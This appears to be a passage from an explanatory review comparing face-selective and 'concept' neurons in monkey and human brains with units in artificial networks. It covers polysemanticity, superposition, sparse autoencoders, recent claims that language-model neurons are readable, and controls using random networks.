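The experiments above mostly summarise a cell's response to each picture as a single number. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), from Doris Tsao's group, followed the response over time and found that face cells seem to use two codes, one after the other. They recorded from face-selective regions in three macaques while showing the animals more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 objects for 150 milliseconds each.

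They described every picture by 60 numbers derived from fc6, the AlexNet layer that contains the butterfly unit. They then fitted each cell's firing rate $r$ as a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of 60 numbers for a picture, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's list of weights. The weights define an axis, the direction in which changing a picture raises the cell's firing rate. The team calculated one axis for each cell from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces. If the cell responds to faces as it does to other objects, the two axes should match.

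Over the response as a whole, the weights for faces and objects were almost uncorrelated on the two most important dimensions, at 0.16 and −0.07. But in 20-millisecond windows, the face and object axes pointed in similar directions between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture came on, towards the part of the space where faces lie. Then the face axis changed within less than 20 milliseconds, and in 62% of the cells it clearly reversed on those two dimensions. The object axis stayed the same throughout.

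The early code is good for telling faces from objects, and the later code is good for telling faces apart. When the team reconstructed faces from the recordings, the later responses produced more identifiable faces than the early ones, if there were enough cells. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late responses, and vice versa.

These findings fit Vinken and colleagues' result better than they might seem to. A cell's responses to objects can predict that it will fire more for faces than for objects, because the early code points towards faces for both kinds of picture, but those responses can still fail to predict which faces will drive the cell most after the switch.

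Shi and colleagues also tested whether any strong response would trigger the switch. Animal bodies without visible heads drove the cells more strongly on average than some faces did, yet the code did not change. Some degraded faces triggered the switch despite producing weak responses. The switch is therefore better evidence of a face-specific process than a high firing rate is, because it depends on what is in the picture and not on how strongly the cell fires. The trigger could still be a combination of visual features. Dog faces had variable effects, and illusory faces had weaker ones. In *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026), Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, said the switch might reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience, and not necessarily a move from detection to discrimination.

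The result does not hold for units like the one from 2012. When Shi and colleagues applied the same analysis to fc6 units in AlexNet, the face and object axes were correlated, as expected, because each of these units has a single axis by construction. AlexNet is a feedforward network and computes one activation per unit for each picture, so a unit has no later response in which it could switch codes. Shi and colleagues suspect that the switch depends on recurrent connections, through which cells in the same region influence one another, and a model with such connections reproduced the reversal.

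### Face-selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can control which images an artificial network is trained on. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained to classify objects, froze all the weights except those of the final layer, and retrained that layer to separate faces from objects. All five networks then classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly.

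Between 10% and 20% of the units feeding the final layer had activations that correlated with correct face classification. Some of these must be false positives, because about 5% of units would pass the statistical threshold by chance. The retraining can't have created the rest, since the weights that determine when those units fire were frozen. The final layer learned to use features that training on objects had already produced.

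The networks also showed two effects familiar from human vision. They classified most illusory faces as objects, but they classified 13% to 20% of them as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. Turning real faces upside down lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points.

It is less certain how little these networks had seen of faces. Zhao and colleagues write that all human faces in the ImageNet pictures were blurred, while Sharma and colleagues note that ImageNet does contain some faces. Even blurring would leave the outline of the head and the body. For a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues therefore had eight assistants remove pictures of people from a smaller collection, and made a second version without people or animals. Face-selective units appeared in similar proportions in networks trained on either version. However, the networks trained without animals misclassified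 24% to 41% of ordinary objects as faces, and in two of the five the illusory-face effect was no longer statistically significant.

These results help explain why Le and colleagues still found a unit with some ability to pick out faces after they removed detectable faces from the training frames. Some face-selective units appear even in untrained networks, as a later section discusses.

Training on faces doesn't necessarily produce units with simple meanings either. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units at the top of a face-recognition network, using 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. On average, the person's identity explained 69% of the variation in a unit's activation. With so few pictures of each person, identity would explain about 16% even if activations were random, so identity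 strongly affects every unit's activation.

But no unit represented one person. Sixteen randomly chosen units were enough to tell people apart with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activations also differed with gender in 71.5% of units and with viewpoint in 54.7%, although each explained less than 1% of a typical unit's variation. Combined across all 512 units, these small effects predicted gender correctly 91% of the time and the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees.

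Someone who saw only one unit's activation therefore couldn't tell how much of it came from the person and how much from the angle of the photograph. Face cells in monkeys are ambiguous in a similar way. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) reports that drastically different faces, constructed for the experiment, produced identical responses in a single cell.

### Cells that respond to a picture and a name

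Some cells in the human brain respond to more than a person's appearance. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a deep part of the brain that includes the hippocampus. According to Nature News (2005), one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In another patient, a cell responded to various pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

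The cell's response to the written name "Halle Berry" rules out the explanations considered so far. The letters have no skin colour, eyes or facial layout, so no visual feature of her face could explain the response. The drawings are weaker evidence, because a drawing of a face keeps much of its shape.

However, such a cell responds to one person and would miss almost every other face, so it is not a face detector. Cao et al. (2025) call these cells identity neurons and contrast them with cells whose activity varies with facial features.

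A response to both a name and a picture could also come from learned association. Suppose one group of cells responds to Berry's face and another to the letters of her name. If the face and name often appear together, both groups could come to drive a third cell. That cell would then respond to both, although all the recognition happened in the first two groups. It would usefully link the name and the face, but its response alone wouldn't show that it carries any further information about who Berry is. Association is plausible because identity neurons are found in the amygdala and hippocampus, where researchers think they help to form memories of events.

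Another case shows how hard it is to tell what such a cell responds to. According to a UCLA press release, *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), recordings from one patient's hippocampus showed responses to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". Pictures of a Baha'i temple also produced a response. The response to the written words is consistent with at least three explanations for this. The temple may have shared visual features with the opera house, the patient may have mistaken one for the other, or the patient may have linked the two in memory.

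Artificial networks contain similar units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in one version of CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures with text. The unit fires for photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and spiders, and for the word "spider". The paper compares it with a unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that fires for photographs of people's faces but not significantly for drawings of them. The older unit must depend on something that photographs of faces have and drawings lack, while the CLIP unit fires despite far greater changes in appearance.

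Association is an obvious explanation for CLIP, because it was trained to match pictures with their captions. Spider-Man and a real spider don't look much alike, but captions for both contain the word "spider". Goh et al. also found a unit for the television series *Friends* that fires for Jennifer Aniston, which also fits an association learned from captions.

The link between words and pictures can also mislead CLIP, which may classify an object as whatever is written on a label stuck to it. Researchers could test this link further by retraining the network without any examples that pair a certain person's name with their picture, much as Le and colleagues removed faces from the training frames. If a unit still responded to both the name and the face, a direct association between them could not be the reason.

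## Units that respond to several unrelated things

CLIP's Spider-Man unit responds to things that look different, but captions connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described unit 4e:55 of Inception v1, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such a unit is called polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The picture that activated it most contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to both cats and cars, "not some subtle shared feature".

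If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, how reliably its firing indicates a cat depends heavily on how common each is in the pictures. Suppose the unit fires for 90% of cat faces, 90% of car fronts and nothing else. In 1,000 pictures with 40 cat faces and 20 car fronts, it fires for 36 cats and 18 cars, so two thirds of the pictures that activate it show a cat. In 1,000 pictures from a street camera, with 5 cat faces and 300 car fronts, that share is below 2%.

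A later layer has more information than someone who watches only this unit, because it also receives activations from units that respond to wheels or fur. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for researchers who trace connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Three features in two units

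Olah and colleagues proposed that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by overlapping them. A feature here is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to. For example, two units whose activations can be negative could store three features, "cat", "car" and "dog". Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the two activations, (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a dog. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the products and sets a negative sum to zero.

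| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered "cat" | Recovered "car" | Recovered "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit is much use alone. For example, unit 1 has the same activation for a car and a dog. When only one feature is present, the later layer recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

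The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears independently in half of all pictures, 57% do. A layer of *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, which don't interfere at all, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

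*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that researchers have produced superposition in toy networks, so it occurs in at least some situations. For a real network, Olah and colleagues' evidence was a circuit, a group of connected units, in Inception v1. One layer has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. That unit fed several units in the next layer that otherwise seemed to detect dogs, and they found no pure car unit there. Since the network already had a clean car signal and then mixed it with others, they interpreted the mixing as a way of saving units.

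A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen, one of which is that features don't line up with units. For example, if two units represent a cat as (0.71, 0.71) and a car as (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features and the two directions don't interfere.

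Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give another reason why a unit might respond to unrelated things. Their example is a language model with a single unit that can only be on or off. Four kinds of text, A to D, are equally common, and a different word follows each. If the unit fires only for A, the model predicts that word perfectly but guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the unit with two meanings, even though the model does not store features in overlapping directions.

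### How sparse autoencoders try to separate the features

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, researchers might be able to recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues tried this in a small language model whose only MLP layer has 512 units. One of those units responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. It works on the same principle as the 2012 network, which rebuilt its input while keeping few units active. But its input is another network's activations, and its code is larger than its input. If $x$ is the list of 512 activations for a piece of text, the autoencoder approximates it by a sum of directions:

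$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of code element $i$, a fixed unit vector of 512 numbers, and $f_i$ is how active the element is, which is never negative. The vector $b$ is constant. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$, which favours rebuilding each $x$ from a few elements.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points. They examined one with 4,096 features in detail and judged the typical feature to be interpretable. The result made sparse autoencoders a standard tool for studying language models.

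They took no position on whether a network is really composed of these features or the features are just a convenient description. The two-unit example shows why the question is hard. A cat and a car together give activations of (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can rebuild them with its "cat" and "car" elements, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2. With a spare element, it can instead point that element in the direction (0.5, 0.87) and rebuild the same activations for a penalty of 1. The penalty is therefore lower with a separate "cat with car" element, although the network stores only three features. The next section returns to this problem with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks.

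### The case for reading the units directly

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread those examples. The paper claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, and that most units in current language models are readable without a sparse autoencoder.

The cat-and-car unit is the best-known example. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes the new interpretation, in which the unit detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, the front of a car and jets of water from a fireboat. Round things lower its weighted sum. According to this account, the original search for an ideal picture relied on shortcuts and produced whiskers and fur because Inception v1's training photographs contained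 so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also studied what suppressed the unit most.

Someone could test this by showing the unit V shapes with no cat or car, and cat faces whose outline is not a V. The cats' legs in the original description also need an explanation. But even under the new interpretation, we couldn't infer a cat from the unit's firing, because the unit would detect a visual feature that cats share with flames rather than have several unrelated meanings. The previous section described the same problem for faces.

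The hidden car signal matters more to the theory. Superposition requires a later unit to recover the car signal from the combination of "dog" units, as the later layer does in the two-unit example. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this. According to Cammarata, the team traced the circuit, cut connections in it, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The car signal continues from there to the units that classify cars, so the network uses it as part of a description ("a car, seen from the front") rather than as a signal hidden among unrelated ones. Cammarata also reports never having seen another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

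Cammarata also examines what happens when a network has too few units. The last layer of Inception v1 originally seemed to have almost no interpretable units. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of the layer's units easy to interpret. Across versions that differ 300-fold in size, smaller networks have broader units, such as one for all cars where a larger network has separate units for different kinds. In a more extreme test, the team cut an early layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. All ten remained interpretable, and one unit for curves and rings covered what ten separate curve detectors had covered before. If a shortage of units forces networks to combine unrelated features, some of these ten units should have responded to unrelated things.

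These tests still depend on people deciding what a unit's inputs have in common, and annotators in the BERT experiment saw a pattern in 14% of random sets. A different design starts from a known list of units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 units to imitate a layer of 8,192 units, few of which are active at a time. With one eighth as many units, the small layer reproduced the large one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. Researchers can then compare each unit in the small layer with the units it replaced.

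In language models, Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole, because in current models a strongly negative activation can matter as much as a strongly positive one. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used older tools and an older model.

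Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a unit gains new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. One unit detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these meanings would think they were unrelated.

### Predictions and circuits

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's at the interpretability company Goodfire tested some of these claims more strictly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that units have most of their influence through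 the highest 3% and the lowest 3% of their activations. But Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, the top 10% of pictures accounted for less than a third of a unit's effect, so the result may not apply to image models.

Next, they grouped the cases in which a unit fires by the unit's role in the network's calculation. Most units had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others, though the team says some units really are polysemantic. Finally, AI agents experimented on units and wrote descriptions of them. Another model, given only a description, predicted whether the unit would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text. Models could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

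Predicting when a unit will fire on new text gives much better evidence for a description than finding a theme in the top examples, but random text makes the test easy. If a unit fires only for sad poems about the sea, the description "poetry" will rarely be wrong on random passages, because few of them are poems. The base rate also matters, as it did for the 2012 face unit. If a unit fires in 1% of passages and its description predicts correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the unit fires, only about 16% of the predicted firings would be real.

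In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, needs to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked the units by an estimate of their effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Setting only those 200 or so units to their averages removed almost all of the preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder elements were no smaller.

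Individual units looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured the layer's output after the network had mixed its units together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues' result removes one practical reason for preferring autoencoders, though a small circuit can still contain units with several meanings. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

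Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A later section describes their method.

### Fewer units in proportion, but more in total

The figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, must keep at every token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their units for every token, larger models need a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many units as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

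| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are far higher than the 200 units in Arora and colleagues' circuit because they cover everything the model does to predict ordinary text, not just one choice between a singular and a plural verb. Fully explaining a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would involve hundreds of thousands of activations, even if every unit had a clear meaning.

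The same study qualifies the original figure, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active units kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the units together, instead of within each layer, lowered it to 12%.

The router may also make units look more selective than they are, since an expert's units receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method in place of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. The router therefore seems to account for much of the selectivity in those two models. Its effect may be smaller in the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

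None of this directly contradicts Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main meaning, because it concerns how many units are needed at once, not how many meanings each pole has.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several choices. One is the level below which researchers ignore an activation. A unit that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another is how broadly to define a concept, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. Counting poles instead of units also raises the figure. A unit with dogs at one pole and legal terms at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If the poles were independent and 90% of them had one job, about 81% of units would have one job at each pole, and those two jobs could be unrelated.

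Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that people can identify in different contexts, even if ordinary language has no name for it. Under this definition, a unit can have a single unfamiliar meaning, such as "symmetrical and facing the camera". But the definition also makes it easier to find some concept that covers everything a unit responds to. Researchers can guard against fitting a concept after the fact by writing it down first and then predicting the unit's response to new inputs, including near misses.

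Recursive generalization can also produce a unit whose activation doesn't identify one thing. 高 gives the example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and to round things, and eventually to broccoli. The mixture isn't arbitrary, because each step makes sense and the history explains why rapeseed and broccoli share a unit. But knowing this history doesn't help someone tell whether a picture shows rapeseed, since broccoli also makes the unit fire.

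What a unit seems to mean can also depend on the texts used to test it. In the BERT experiment, one unit seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of sentences. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including patterns the model has never seen, gibberish, system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model) and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Even a large sample can miss a rare meaning. If a unit also responds to something that appears in one passage in a million, a random sample of 100,000 passages has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A passage that activates the unit more strongly than any known text confirms that the description names something the unit responds to, but doesn't rule out that it responds to other things.

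### One job on the input side

Even a unit with a single, well-tested meaning might have no effect on anything else. Barez and colleagues therefore say that a unit corresponds to the concept "blue" only if its activation is high for the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. They call a unit polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and changing its activations affects behaviour related to both. By that standard, 4e:55's responses to cats and cars are not enough to make it polysemantic.

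Olah and colleagues had asked for similar evidence when they argued that certain units in Inception v1 detect curves. Four of their seven arguments concern the pictures that make the units fire, including artificial curves and photographs rotated step by step. Two concern how the input weights produce the response, and one of these involved setting the weights by hand to recreate it. Only one concerns how the rest of the network uses the curve signals, which later circle and spiral detectors use in the way one would expect.

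A description of what activates a unit can leave open what the unit does. In a study by Arora and colleagues, one unit was automatically described as responding to "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". This is a single role, described clearly enough to test, but the description fits a unit that helps the model name the capital, one that only tracks the sentence's grammar, or one that nothing depends on. The researchers asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the unit's activation up and down. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The unit's role could be guessed from the description, but the intervention was needed to connect it with the step from a state to its capital.

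## Face units without learning, and units that only compress data

Two explanations of a face-selective unit do not assume that the network knows anything about faces. One is that the selectivity needs no learning, because a large collection of random units will include some that respond more strongly to faces by chance. The other is that the network learned only to compress its training pictures, and the face unit is a by-product. Both challenge the third premise of the 2012 argument, that the unit's response reflects something the network learned about faces.

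### Face-selective units in random networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, with random weights in its five convolutional layers. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The last convolutional layer applies each of its 256 filters at 169 positions, giving 43,264 units. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any group of non-faces, with a p-value below 0.001 and no correction for the number of units.

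On average, 250 units passed in each of 100 random networks, or about 0.58% of the layer. Chance variation between pictures can't explain this. If no unit had any preference, about 22 units would pass a single comparison at this threshold, and each unit had to pass several comparisons. The units also preferred faces in new photographs.

They exist because random weights still give each unit preferences. Let $w$ be a unit's weights, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations that faces and chairs produce in the layer below. The unit's average weighted sum is then higher for faces by

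$$w\cdot\Delta$$

With random weights, this number is as likely to be positive as negative, and it varies more from unit to unit when $\Delta$ is large. Some units will therefore strongly favour faces, and others chairs. Units can favour other categories in the same way. In follow-up analyses, Baek and colleagues found 772 units that preferred horns, 465 that preferred faces and 7 that preferred hands. They also found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with more units for categories whose pictures produced similar activations.

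The test is also easy to pass. The team used 200 pictures from each group, so a unit's average response to faces needs to be only about a third of a standard deviation above its average response to another group. If responses follow bell curves, a unit that barely passes would correctly classify 57% of pictures in an equal mix of faces and pictures from the other group. Sharma and colleagues required a full standard deviation at their recording sites in monkeys, which corresponds to 69% correct. Many of the random units exceeded the minimum, since their typical selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 face cells in monkeys.

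Stricter tests have found less evidence of face units in untrained networks. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports category-selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. It required a t-value above 7, which with 200 pictures per group means a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The units also had to pass on a second set of pictures. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* describes candidate face units in an untrained ResNet-50 whose preference did not carry over to new test sets. The studies used different architectures and layers, so they don't directly contradict Baek and colleagues. Weak preferences for faces seem common in random networks, but it is uncertain whether any units in those networks prefer faces reliably.

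Training can strengthen or weaken these preferences. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet, its face units became less selective, whether or not pictures with recognisable faces had been removed. Selectivity rose when they added faces as a labelled category. After that training, the network still had fewer face-selective units than before any training, but a classifier using those units detected faces better. The number of face-selective units is therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned about faces.

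The random networks also weaken one argument in favour of the 2012 unit, that it kept responding when the head turned. Baek and colleagues found face-preferring units in random networks whose responses did not differ significantly between five head angles, from one profile to the other. The test included only 10 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, some of the 2012 unit's tolerance may come from the architecture, and crediting it to learning would require running the same test on the 2012 network before training.

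### Networks and monkeys that never saw faces

In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained an AlexNet on ImageNet pictures without faces. They removed every picture in which software or either of two people found a human or primate face, including cartoon faces. This left 662,619 pictures in 736 categories. They compared this network with a standard AlexNet. For the last two rows of the table, they used pictures of faces to train new classifiers on the output of each network's convolutional layers.

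| | Trained without faces | Trained normally |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective filters in the last convolutional layer | 2 | 4 |
| Their response to faces, divided by their response to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Faces correctly told from 204 kinds of object | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Face photographs matched to the right person out of 133 | 69.3% | 65.9% |

Two face filters may be no more than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues tested 256 filters on 205 categories. If each filter were equally likely to respond most strongly to any category, about 1.25 filters would be expected to respond most strongly to faces. Five more networks trained without faces had one or two face filters each. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the normal network, where one filter responded 6.7 times as strongly to faces as to any other category.

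The normal network's face filters responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones, while the deprived network's did not. But removing the faces also nearly halved the training set and eliminated 264 categories, so differences between the networks may not be due to the missing faces alone.

The deprived network's success with faces must come from features of other things, as in Zhao and colleagues' networks and Le and colleagues' control without detectable faces. The deprived network was slightly better than the normal one at telling people apart, so strong face selectivity isn't necessary for recognising individuals. Xu and colleagues suggest that it did better because its activations for different faces were less alike.

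Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, the brain regions that respond more to faces than to objects. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised by carers in welders' masks. The macaques could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Normally raised monkeys had robust face patches by 200 days of age, but in brain scans the deprived monkeys' selectivity for faces was weak, inconsistent or absent. The deficit was specific to faces, since the deprived monkeys' regions for hands, bodies and scenes developed in the usual places, and on average more of their cortex responded selectively to hands than in normally raised monkeys. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, their face regions stayed weaker than normal even after later exposure to faces.

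The contrast with the networks may come partly from how activity was measured. Arcaro and colleagues measured it in cubes of tissue one millimetre across, each containing many thousands of cells. If 0.6% of those cells preferred faces, as in Baek and colleagues' random networks, the average activity in a cube would hardly change. The experiment therefore shows that a face region needs experience of faces, but the monkeys may still have had scattered cells that weakly preferred them.

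Other evidence suggests that some response to faces exists from birth. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that were raised for several months without seeing faces and still preferred faces when they saw them. *Face detection mechanisms* cites recordings of babies one to four days old whose brain activity differed when they saw a face-like pattern. But a newborn's brain isn't random, because evolution has shaped its connections. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth have face-selective responses when they touch 3D-printed faces. This shows that sight isn't necessary for such responses, but these people may have learned about faces by touch.

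### Readable features in random language models

The previous section left open whether a sparse autoencoder's elements are parts of the network or only a convenient description of its activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe what activated each element, then tested whether the description helped a model tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

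In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They were close to useless only in a control where every word received a new random vector each time it appeared, so the network's input didn't identify the word.

A random network can have readable features because its input has them. Suppose that a word's input vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many features, almost all zero, and $D$ holds their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ then produces

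$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The same few features are present, but in new directions. An autoencoder can find them even though the network has done nothing useful with them. Real layers also apply non-linear functions such as ReLU, and in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, a random network with such functions sometimes made its input look even sparser.

The features differed in kind, but the interpretability score did not capture the difference. Most elements from random networks responded to one word or a few specific words. In trained networks, elements from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which is consistent with more abstract features.

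In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

One of these restrictions still leaves considerable room for learning. It required each element's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of one of the tested models typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good scores for that version therefore don't prove that learning was unnecessary. They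 do show that the usual measures give similar scores to a freely trained autoencoder and one with much less freedom.

### Testing a unit against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

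The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random versions of the network. If $T$ is the score of the trained network and $T_b$ is the score of random network $b$, then

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with } T_b\geq T}{B+1}$$

The paper applies this test to classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random versions. Much of this information is already in the words, and random layers pass it on.

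The same reasoning applies to face selectivity. A unit can score well because the face pictures differ from the others in simple ways, because the architecture helps, because researchers searched through many units, or because the network learned something. The first three explanations also apply to a random network with the same architecture, tested on the same pictures and searched in the same way, so only a higher score in the trained network is evidence of learning. Anyone who claims that training produced a face detector therefore needs to compare the trained network with a random one.

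The 2012 study used one random network, the same network before training, and its best unit scored almost 15 points lower than the best unit after training. With a single random network, the formula can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks, all scoring lower than the trained one. Still, another set of random weights would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

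A high score in a random network still reflects real selectivity. A random unit that fires more for faces carries some information about them, and later training could use that information.

The number of test pictures also affects how many units appear selective. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examined a report that 9.6% of units in an object-recognition network responded selectively to the number of items in a picture. With 20 pictures for each combination of conditions, the share fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With few enough pictures, the original analysis also found number-selective units in a random network.

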